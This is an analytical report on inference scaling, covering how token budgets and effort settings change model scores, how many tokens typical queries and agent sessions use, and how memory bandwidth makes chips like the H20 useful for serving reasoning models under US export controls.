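### Long tasks on recent models

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has measured how larger token budgets affect models' performance on long tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that in cybersecurity tests with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, which ordinary users could afford.

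AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts such results into the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the compute budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased this length about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. If the trend between those two budgets is smooth, a tenfold cut from 50 million tokens would reduce the 14 hours to about three.

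This loss is much larger than the logarithmic success rates suggest, but the two findings are compatible. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. If a test contains tasks of many lengths, each larger budget brings another group of longer tasks within reach, and the overall score rises slowly. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks*, a post on the Alignment Forum, separates using more tokens on the same task, which may bring shrinking returns, from using more tokens on a larger task, which needs them because there is more to do. A model given a tenth of the tokens for a 14-hour task may run out before it finishes.

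In AISI's exercise The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. No model finished the exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI reported that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

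*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of work by running six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests with the same software. It measures how much the models improved when the budget rose from the highest that published evaluations usually allow to a much larger one.

| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
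|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work in a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

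The two software tests gained little because their usual budgets were already large and the increases were small. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. All five figures are somewhat high because McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit repeatedly and counted a success if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most of the tests.

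Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. They solved harder problems and did so more reliably, and on every test except HealthBench their scores rose faster once they had begun to succeed. This is the steeper curve Ord asked for in 2025. A fixed cut in tokens may therefore hurt users of a 2026 model more than it would have hurt users of an older one, and the amplification argument depends on this pattern.

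Research and optimisation problems often have no final right answer, so an agent can keep improving its solution for as long as the budget lasts. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 such problems, which ranged from packing shapes to speeding up code for GPUs. It compared the agents with the simple alternative of starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. If one side makes ten equally good independent attempts and the other makes one, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten attempts wins 10 times in 11. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, that is a lead of 400 points.

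Several agents gained more than 400 points from the first tenfold increases in tokens, and did better than fresh starts because they were learning from their earlier work. By the largest budgets, the gains of all four had fallen below 400 points on the combined results, so starting again would have worked better. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that splitting a budget helps only after each attempt has enough tokens to make progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

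### Effort settings

Most users choose an effort setting and never see a token budget. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at different settings on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The model scored 58 at low effort and 66 at maximum effort, where it used 11 times as many output tokens. At the setting just below maximum, it scored 65 and cost 28% less per task than at maximum.

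Higher effort can improve professional work that no program can check. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 had an Elo rating of 1,223 at low effort and 1,470 at medium. With that gap, medium effort would win about four in five comparisons against low effort.

A lower setting does not always save compute. ARC-AGI-3, a later ARC Prize test, puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running the model. When the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. When the software also preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, extra effort made almost no difference to the score, which was between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including with reasoning switched off. Among the runs with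 preserved reasoning, the one with reasoning switched off was the most expensive, at $23,457 compared with $17,332 at maximum effort, probably because the model needed more moves.

### Tasks that gain nothing, and answers that get worse

HealthBench is the clearest recent case of a test on which working longer doesn't improve scores. All six models plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. Ten shorter attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, but this assumes that somebody can recognise the best of the ten, which a patient usually can't.

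The research organisation Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined. Reasoning models had little advantage in a test of creative writing or in one of identifying where a photograph was taken. Since most benchmarks use questions with checkable answers, the share of everyday requests that gain nothing could well be higher. In OpenAI's comparisons, people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

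Extra compute can also make an answer worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its answers and found that it changed about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. They largely avoided the damage by choosing among all the versions of an answer instead of taking the last. McFadyen and colleagues saw models reach a good answer on HealthBench and then move away from it.

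ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that o3's longer answers were more often wrong. Harder puzzles also take longer, so this doesn't show that the length caused the errors, as inverse scaling would require. Comparing identical puzzles removes the difference in difficulty. When o3 solved a puzzle at both medium and high effort, it consistently used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answer.

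The model's ability can also limit what extra compute achieves. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia models, an older open family, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any. Snell and colleagues made almost no progress on their hardest group of problems with any method. In the formula for repeated attempts, if the chance p of success on one attempt is zero, the chance of success in k attempts is zero for every k. When a model cannot do a task at all, a country gains nothing from having enough chips to run it longer.

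### Gains from training and gains from longer thinking

Reasoning models do better partly because reinforcement learning has changed their weights and partly because they write more before they answer. A chip shortage during deployment can take away only the extra writing. About a year after o1's release, Epoch AI tried to separate the two effects with a measure called compute-equivalent gain.

Epoch fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of ordinary models to their benchmark scores. It used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the amount the ordinary model had received. For GPT-4o and o1 on graduate-level science questions, the ratio was about nine. Across the pairs and tests Epoch examined, its central estimate was about ten, with estimates ranging from one to 100.

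Users could switch extended thinking on and off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let Epoch separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer traces. Epoch assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. It therefore attributed the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off to the training, and the further improvement with thinking on to the longer traces. The two contributed about equally. Since the gains multiply, each accounts for a factor of about three in a tenfold total. Extended thinking increased the model's output by a factor of 10 to 20, so cutting output by that much would lose the equivalent of a threefold increase in pre-training but keep the gain from reasoning training. But even with thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so part of the gain credited to training also uses extra tokens.

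The even split comes from one pair of models and a guess about how they are related. Ord gives inference a larger share. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises one of his essays as showing that most of the recent gains in reasoning come from using much more compute each time the model runs. If he is right, a chip shortage would remove more of the progress since o1 than Epoch's estimate implies.

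### What a tenfold cut would cost

Agents would lose the most on long tasks. With a cut from 100 million tokens to 10 million, no model AISI has tested could complete The Last Ones, and a cut from 50 million would shorten the cybersecurity tasks that the best models reliably complete from 14 hours to roughly three. Scores on FrontierMath, which tests hard mathematics, would fall by about 12 points. Performance on software work would also fall if the cut left only about a million tokens, but a provider already using 30 million could cut almost half of them and lose only a fraction of a point.

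Losses would be smaller on general use of the kind the Intelligence Index measures, where cutting output tokens 11-fold lowered Fable 5.1's score from 66 to 58. o3's score on the puzzles would fall by about five points. A user with an optimisation problem would still get a working solution, but it would usually be worse than one made with ten times the compute.

Reducing compute would not affect answers to easy questions if the model already reaches the same answers at a lower setting. On HealthBench, a provider could cut a 160,000-token budget to about 16,000 without measurably affecting the answers, but a further tenfold cut might make them worse.

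## How much compute a query uses, and how fast that has grown

Cutting the tokens available to a service hurts it only if it was using them. Most published figures on token use come from difficult tests run at high effort. Ordinary questions need far fewer tokens than these tests, though a single agent task can need far more.

### Operations per query

Every weight that takes part in processing a token contributes one multiplication and one addition. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and these are the active parameters. The model also performs attention, in which it relates each token to the ones before it. The compute per query is therefore roughly

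C ≈ k × (2 × N × T + A)

where C is now the number of operations, N the number of active parameters, T the number of tokens, A the operations for attention, and k the number of attempts or agent steps. An agent's steps usually differ in length, so for an agent the sum runs over the steps one by one.

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Ignoring attention, a 500-token answer takes 2 × 37 billion × 500 operations, or about 3.7 × 10¹³. A 10,000-token answer, most of it reasoning trace, takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁴. An H200 can in theory perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the short answer would take about 0.02 seconds and the long one about 0.37. In practice both take much longer, mainly because the chip has to wait for data from memory.

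Attention makes the long answer more expensive than this. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), attention adds the following number of operations for each token:

2 × (d_k + d_v) × L × heads × layers

L is the context length. Each layer has many attention heads that do this work in parallel, and d_k and d_v are the lengths of the two lists of numbers a head uses for every earlier token. R1 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and its lists hold 192 and 128 numbers, which gives about 5 million operations per token of context. While R1 writes a 10,000-token answer, its context averages 5,000 tokens, so attention adds about 25 billion operations per token written to the 74 billion from the weights.

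R1 also stores its context in a compressed form. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly quadruples the arithmetic of attention during generation but greatly reduces the data moved. If so, the long answer takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, while the short one takes only slightly more than before. The long answer then needs about 40 times as much arithmetic for 20 times as many tokens, although the chip does some of that arithmetic in time it would otherwise have spent waiting.

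T includes the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, although most published comparisons count only output. A request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens takes at least twice as much arithmetic for the input as for the output, according to Epoch's calculation for Kimi K2.6, a large open Chinese model. The chips can process the input tokens in parallel, which is more efficient per token, but they still have to process all of them.

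### Tokens on hard benchmarks

The largest increases come from early reasoning models on difficult questions. In Epoch AI's benchmark runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a two- to threefold increase over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. The combined increase was 20- to 60-fold between models that Anthropic released four months apart. But the benchmarks lean towards competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which need far more working than most chatbot questions.

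The gap looks smaller on a recent model and a broader set of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 12 million output tokens over the whole Intelligence Index with reasoning switched off, and scored 45. At maximum effort, it wrote 60 million, five times as many, and scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis, on what appears to be the same version of the index. Cerebras' *The economics of AI reasoning* puts the increase from no reasoning to maximum reasoning at 5 to 10 times on coding and agent benchmarks. Cerebras sells chips for fast inference and so benefits from interest in the cost of reasoning, but its range is consistent with the Astra result. The multiplier is probably lower than Epoch's because these tests require code, commands and long documents, which take many tokens even without a reasoning trace.

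Users also don't get maximum effort by default. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for all five effort settings on a later version of the index.

| Effort | Output tokens for the whole index | Score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 18.2 million | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 25.6 million | 55 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 32.3 million | 55 | 9.4 |
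| Maximum | 54.3 million | 57 | 19.2 |

The default setting uses a third as many tokens as the maximum and scores five points lower. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a wider range for Claude Opus 5 on a test of professional work, where the model produced about eight times as many tokens at maximum effort as at low effort. A provider's choice of default can therefore change its token use as much as moving to a new generation of models does.

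Growth in the totals is harder to measure because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its index. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million output tokens to complete the index, GPT-5.1 used 81 million and Gemini 3 Pro used 92 million, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. Claude Fable 5.1 used 143.7 million at maximum effort in September 2026, but on different tests.

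Token use rose between successive models at one leading company and fell at another. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. At maximum effort, OpenAI's Astra, released on 3 September, used a third as many tokens per coding task as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. So, at least on benchmarks, the steep rise of 2024 and 2025 did not continue for every model in 2026.

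### Tokens on an ordinary question

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* tested a wider range of difficulty in the summer of 2025. Many companies hide the full reasoning trace, so the study counted the tokens each company charged for. Five of the questions, such as the capital of Australia, needed a one-word answer and no reasoning, but reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on them on average. The mathematics problems took fewer than 10,000 tokens on average, though Nous had left out harder ones that might have exceeded its 30,000-token limit.

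A multiplier can be misleading on questions this easy. A 300-token trace before a one-word answer makes the output several hundred times longer, yet the whole response uses less compute than a few paragraphs of ordinary chat. The number of extra tokens is what matters to a provider, and it is small on easy questions.

The amount also depends on the model. Open models typically used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple questions. The gap was narrower in mathematics and logic than in general knowledge. Nous Research found that newer versions of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen models used more tokens than earlier ones, while the closed models were using fewer. In mid-2025, the Chinese models that were easiest to obtain therefore tended to need more tokens for the same answer, which is a disadvantage in a country short of chips.

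One of the mathematics problems asks for the largest number of apples on any of six trees, given the total and the pattern. A May 2025 version of R1 used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b used 268. The difference in computation is larger still, because gpt-oss-120b has only about 5 billion active parameters. By the formula, again without attention, R1 needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ operations for its trace and gpt-oss-120b about 2.7 × 10¹². R1 thus used 12 times as many tokens and more than 80 times as much arithmetic. Since OpenAI does not disclose the size of GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can't make this conversion for its leading models, and a comparison of tokens alone may be badly wrong about compute. (A Chinese company can also download gpt-oss-120b and run it instead of R1 wherever it is good enough.)

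Real traffic differs from any set of test questions. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from software developers and other users to hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through it. The records included the length of each request and response but not the text. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average response grew from about 150 tokens to 400, which the paper attributes mostly to reasoning. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000.

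The figure of 400 includes any reasoning trace. By the end of the period, reasoning models handled more than half of all tokens on the service, yet the average response was less than three times as long as before they existed. Many requests are single steps in an agent's work, where the model writes only a short command, so the average understates what a whole task uses. Still, it is strong evidence that a typical request in 2025 did not produce a 10,000-token trace.

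### The share of traffic that uses reasoning

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users had to pick a reasoning model such as o3 from a menu. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, came with software that automatically passed harder questions to a reasoning model. Willison (2025) quotes figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published three days after the launch. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to the Plus plan, which costs $20 a month (Fast Company, *You're using ChatGPT all wrong*, 2025), it had risen from 7% to 24%.

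These percentages make it possible to estimate the effect on average token use. If a fraction f of queries use reasoning, and reasoning multiplies the output by m, the average output rises by a factor of

1 + f × (m − 1)

If m is 15, the middle of Epoch's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, average output is 14% higher than it would be without reasoning when the reasoning share is 1%, nearly double at 7%, and 4.4 times as high at 24%. On these assumptions, the launch of GPT-5 increased average output by about three quarters for free users and by a factor of 2.2 for Plus subscribers, even though most people in both groups still did not use a reasoning model on a given day.

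Both inputs are probably too high for the period. Altman counted users, so someone who got a reasoning model for only one of ten messages in a day still counts as a reasoning user. A multiplier measured on competition mathematics is also too large for everyday questions. But the figures cover only the first days of a new product, and Altman expected the use of reasoning to "greatly increase over time". In the same posts, which Dataconomy reproduces, he announced that OpenAI would have to divide its capacity between ChatGPT, its service for developers, and research.

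OpenRouter's figures rose much faster. Aubakirova and colleagues found that reasoning models handled a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 and more than 50% by November. This share includes prompt tokens, so long requests count for more than short ones. If requests to reasoning models averaged 12,000 tokens and others 3,000, reasoning models could handle half of the tokens with only a fifth of the requests. Programming, which has the longest prompts, grew from about 11% of tokens to more than half in the same year. OpenRouter also attracts developers, who were among the first to adopt reasoning models, so its 50% and ChatGPT's 7% can both be right.

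By late 2026, the share of traffic that goes to reasoning models has become less informative, because the leading models all reason and the effort setting determines how much. The average effort across a large chatbot's traffic would be more useful to know, and OpenAI's two percentages from August 2025 are a poor substitute for it.

### Agents and their input

At each step, an agent's software sends the model the whole record of the session so far: the instructions, the files the agent has opened, and its earlier commands and their results. The model may answer with a single short command. The software runs it, adds the result to the record and sends everything again, so the model processes the same early text dozens of times.

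Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files. At each step, the model writes 300 tokens and the tools return 700. Over 60 steps, the model writes 18,000 tokens. Its input grows from 10,000 tokens at the first step to 69,000 at the last and totals 2.37 million, or about 130 tokens for every token it writes.

The provider can avoid most of that repeated work by keeping a KV cache, which holds in memory the intermediate results that the model produces when it processes text and needs for every later token. The chips then process only new text at each step. In the example, the new text consists of the first 10,000 tokens, 700 tokens of tool results before each of the other 59 steps, and the 18,000 tokens that the model writes. That is 69,300 tokens, about one thirty-fourth of the 2.39 million the chips would process without the cache.

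Prices reflect this saving. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. At those rates, the 60 steps would cost almost $20 without caching and about $1.60 with it, excluding any charge for storing text in the cache. With caching, output accounts for nearly half of the bill but less than 1% of the tokens.

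Results for Fable 5.1, an earlier model, show that it read many more tokens from the cache than it wrote. Anthropic cut the price of cache reads from $1 per million tokens to $0.25 when it released the model, and Artificial Analysis calculated that this saved about $1.40 per task on the Intelligence Index, mostly on agent tasks. At $0.75 saved per million tokens, the average task must have used almost 1.9 million cached tokens. That task cost $3.76 including the cache reads, so with output at $50 per million, it can't have included more than about 66,000 output tokens. The model therefore read at least 28 tokens from the cache for each one it wrote.

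Even with caching, the model performs attention over old text for every new token, and the stored results occupy memory for as long as the provider keeps them. If the software changes something early in the record, such as by replacing old text with a summary, the chips have to process everything after that point again. A large file also has no cached results to reuse the first time an agent opens it.

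Long inputs greatly reduce the number of tokens that chips can generate. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of two recent Nvidia chips, the GB200 and GB300, could have generated 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 if they were running Kimi K2.6 and each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input and the same output, the figure falls to 500 million. This fortyfold drop comes entirely from the longer input and context. It is an upper figure for agents, because the calculation assumes that the chips process the full input of every request. Still, counting only output tokens can misjudge the number of chips a service needs by a larger factor than the one usually attributed to reasoning.

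Agents also differ widely in how many tokens and steps they use to finish a task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that at maximum effort Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, while Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000 for the same score. On the index's professional tasks, Astra took 24 steps on average, GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, and Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both took 60. Astra's shorter sessions may have hurt its results, since it scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on those tasks. Tasks that would take a person days require far more tokens. For example, models needed 30 million or more for the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack.

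Outside benchmarks, the best evidence on agents comes from large employers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI, or about 24 million per person per day. Epoch assumed 25 input tokens for every output token and estimated roughly 1 million output tokens per employee per day, equivalent to as many as 2,000 chat answers of 500 tokens each. The total does not separate cached input from new input. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, but that is a limit, not a measure of actual use.

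Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, had recently been doubling about once a month. This measures the total value of usage, so it doesn't separate the effects of longer tasks, more tasks and more expensive models. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a researcher who switched from Sol to Astra in September would have more than doubled the value of their usage without using more tokens.

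### Which multiplier suits the argument

The estimates differ by orders of magnitude mainly because they measure different things.

| Quantity | Estimate | Date | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended thinking, compared with none (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 10 to 20 times | 2025 | Epoch AI | One model, on difficult benchmark questions |
| Output at maximum effort, compared with no reasoning (GPT-6 Astra) | about 5 times | September 2026 | Artificial Analysis | The default setting uses far fewer tokens than the maximum |
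| Reasoning tokens on a trivial question | hundreds | Summer 2025 | Nous Research | Only five questions |
| Output per request on OpenRouter | from 150 to 400 tokens | Early 2024 to late 2025 | Aubakirova and colleagues | A request is often one step of a longer task |
| ChatGPT users who use reasoning on a given day | from under 1% to 7% (free), from 7% to 24% (Plus) | August 2025 | Altman, quoted by Willison | Counts users instead of queries, days after a launch |
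| Share of OpenRouter tokens handled by reasoning models | from negligible to over 50% | 2025 | Aubakirova and colleagues | Long coding prompts weigh heavily |
| Output per benchmark task | 27,000 tokens (Astra), 78,000 (Fable 5.1) | September 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Maximum effort, and no input tokens |
| Cached input per benchmark task (Fable 5.1) | about 1.9 million tokens | September 2026 | Calculated from prices given by Artificial Analysis | Inferred from a saving, not counted directly |
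| Input and output per Meta employee per day | about 24 million tokens | 2026 | Calculated from totals given by Epoch AI | Unknown share from the cache |

The amplification argument concerns a whole country's demand, so the relevant figure is the average over all queries. Epoch's factor of 10 to 20 applies to a single hard question, not to a large mix of queries. For chat, the 2025 evidence supports an average increase by a factor of about two to four. OpenRouter's responses grew 2.7-fold, and the calculation from Altman's percentages gives a factor of 2 for free users and 4.4 for Plus subscribers. The average may well have risen since, as reasoning became a standard feature.

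That is much less than the 20-fold increase in the two-fleet example, where every query went from 500 tokens to 10,000. The small fleet in that example had capacity for 2 trillion tokens a day, or 2,000 for each of a billion queries. Doubling the average to 1,000 tokens would use only half of that capacity. If everybody used reasoning as much as the estimate for Plus subscribers implies, the average would be about 2,200 tokens, slightly more than the small fleet could handle.

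Agent tasks need a separate count, based on the tokens that chips actually process per completed task after caching, because no sensible multiplier connects a 500-token answer with a 60-step session. Suppose some of the billion queries start the 60-step session described above, the rest need 500 tokens each, and an input token uses as much capacity as an output token. The last assumption somewhat overstates the capacity agents use. With caching, the small fleet runs short once agent sessions make up about 2% of queries, and the large fleet once they make up about 28%. Between those two shares, users lose more from chip denial with each additional agent session. Without caching, the small fleet would run short once agent sessions made up just one query in 1,600.

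## Which chips reasoning models need

The US controls have mostly rated chips by arithmetic speed, but writing a long reasoning trace depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. A chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory, such as Nvidia's H20, could therefore be poor for training but still good for serving a reasoning model.

### Prefill and decode

Chips answer a query in two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, they process all the input tokens in parallel and store the intermediate results in the KV cache. They read each block of weights from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens, so they do a lot of arithmetic for each byte they move. In decode, they generate the output one token at a time. For each new token, they have to read the weights again, along with the KV cache for all the tokens so far, but they do only one token's worth of arithmetic per user, so the arithmetic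 units are idle for much of decode while data arrives from memory.

Kimi K2.6, the open Chinese model in Epoch AI's calculations, has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. An H100 can read about 3.4 terabytes a second from its memory, so a server with eight H100s needs about 18 milliseconds to read all the parameters once. The same server needs about a hundredth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one user's next token.

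Providers therefore serve many users together in a batch, so the chips can read the weights once per step for all of them. Each user still needs a separate KV cache, because each user's text is different. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Kimi's cache takes about 280 megabytes for a user with 8,000 tokens of context and 4.5 GB for one with 128,000. The eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, which leaves 140 GB after the weights, enough for about 500 users at 8,000 tokens but only 31 at 128,000. The reasoning trace also goes into the cache, so a user takes up more memory with every token the model generates while reasoning.

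When memory is full, the provider can't add users even if the chips have arithmetic and bandwidth to spare. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that this limit is important for agents and that the standard model of chip performance misses it by considering only arithmetic and bandwidth. When SemiAnalysis replayed long coding sessions on different systems, the conversations filled the fast memory, and the software had to move part of the cache to ordinary memory or solid-state drives.

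### When arithmetic becomes the limit

Epoch's model from May 2026 covers a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which work as one machine and can read 576 TB/s between them. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. If B is the number of users in the batch, the time in milliseconds to serve them all is about

max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

The left-hand term is the time spent on arithmetic, about 1 millisecond per user for prefill and 0.5 milliseconds per user for decode. The right-hand term is the time spent moving data. Reading the weights 1,000 times takes about 868 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, and reading the caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. The larger term sets the total time, because the software can use idle arithmetic units to process the next users' input while the current users' output is waiting on memory.

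Data movement and arithmetic take equal time at about 870 users. Below that number, data movement limits speed, so adding a user barely slows the others. Above it, arithmetic limits speed, so adding users slows everyone down without raising total output. With 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users.

So longer input makes arithmetic more important, which seems to contradict the common claim that long contexts favour chips with fast memory. This is because Epoch treats the whole input as new text, and attention's arithmetic in prefill grows with the square of the input's length, while the cache grows only in proportion to the length.

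A reasoning model working on a short question, by contrast, spends most of its time in decode. Suppose each user sends 1,000 tokens and the model writes 10,000. Reading the weights 10,000 times takes 8.7 seconds, while prefill takes about 0.1 milliseconds per user. During decode, arithmetic takes no longer per user than reading the cache, so no practical number of users would make arithmetic the limit on this rack. Agents fall in between. An agent that opens large new files needs a lot of prefill, but one that works mostly from cached text spends its time in decode.

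Memory bandwidth constrains real systems more than chip specifications suggest. Epoch fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is lower partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend communicating with one another.

Arithmetic capacity beyond what ordinary decode needs is still useful, though, because providers can use it to speed up decode. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chips read the large model's weights once for several tokens. Epoch estimates that this triples decode speed at a fixed batch size and raises total output by 60 to 100%.

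### The H20

The H20 can do 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 15% of the H100's 989 trillion. But it has more memory (96 GB against 80 GB) and more memory bandwidth (4.0 TB/s against 3.4 TB/s). According to Somala, when few users share the chip, the H20 generates 20% more tokens per second at peak than the H100, with 25% less delay between tokens. The 20% is close to the 18% difference in bandwidth. IFP repeated Somala's figure, calling the H20 20% faster at inference, but left out the condition about few users.

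IFP's estimate for Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent apparently trained on H20s, illustrates the difference between training and inference. Training the model on 2,700 of the chips would have taken between four and nine months. DeepSeek trained V3, a model of about the same size, in under two months on 2,048 H800s.

For inference, the extra memory may matter more than the extra speed. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights take up 671 GB. Eight H20s, with 768 GB, can hold the model and have almost 100 GB left for users' caches. Eight H100s, with 640 GB, can't hold it. Both servers can hold Kimi K2.6, but the H20s have 268 GB left for caches and the H100s have 140 GB, so the H20s can serve nearly twice as many users with long sessions.

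The advantage shrinks or disappears when there is more arithmetic to do. An 8,000-token prompt for Kimi takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations. At full speed with 8-bit numbers, eight H20s could process about four such prompts a second and eight H100s about 25. On decode, the same specifications suggest that an H20 server reaches its arithmetic limit at roughly 200 to 300 users with 8,500 tokens of context each, while an H100 server would fill its memory before it reached its own. (The real number for the H20 is probably higher, since chips fall so far short of their rated bandwidth.)

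DeepSeek's method of compressing the KV cache, which Kimi also uses, makes this worse for the H20 because it adds arithmetic to decode, and the H20 is short of arithmetic capacity. Somala notes that the method shrinks the cache by more than 90%, and argues that this gets more inference out of China's existing chips. That is true of an H800 or an H100.

A company that owns several kinds of chip can compensate for the H20's weak arithmetic by splitting the work. It can run prefill on chips with strong arithmetic, such as the H800s that Chinese companies bought in 2023, and send the finished cache to H20s for decode. H20s are therefore more useful to a company that also has H800s.

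IFP thought that existing law already prohibited the large H20 orders of early 2025. US rules ban exports for a Chinese supercomputer, defined as a system that can do 200 petaflops (200 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) with 32-bit numbers in at most 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach 200 petaflops and would easily fit in that space. To stay below the computing limit, the three Chinese buyers would have had to split their 1.3 million chips among almost 500 separate clusters. IFP considered that unlikely because companies normally prefer large clusters. According to IFP, the government told Nvidia shortly afterwards that the exports violated the supercomputer rule.

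For inference alone, 500 clusters would have been inconvenient but workable. A cluster of 2,700 H20s contains more than 330 eight-chip servers, and each server can run its own copy of R1.

### Do older chips keep up?

Somala's argument that inference favours China also covers chips other than the H20. The arithmetic speed of GPUs had been growing about threefold every two years, but their memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold. Chips typically used about 10% of their arithmetic capacity during decode, compared with 30 to 50% in training, so decode left much of the improvement in new chips unused. Somala estimated that a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70% of a current chip's inference performance. If so, small, scattered clusters of A100s and H800s would stay useful for inference for years after becoming obsolete for training.

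The estimate fits the step from the A100 to the H100, since the A100 has about 60% of the H100's bandwidth, but it fits later generations badly. The H100 has only about 42% of the bandwidth of the B200, which reads 8 TB/s, and Epoch AI gives 22 TB/s for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. From the H100 to the B200, bandwidth grew 2.4-fold and arithmetic speed about 2.5-fold, so bandwidth nearly kept pace.

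Measured performance differs by much more than the roughly 2.5-fold difference in bandwidth. SemiAnalysis found that a GB200 rack produced up to 55 times as much output as H100s, and a rack of the later GB300 up to 65 times as much when both used 8-bit numbers. Nvidia reports that on coding-agent sessions the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's output per megawatt with one large model and up to 80 times with a larger one. These are best cases, and Nvidia sells the chips, but the difference in bandwidth still can't account for them.

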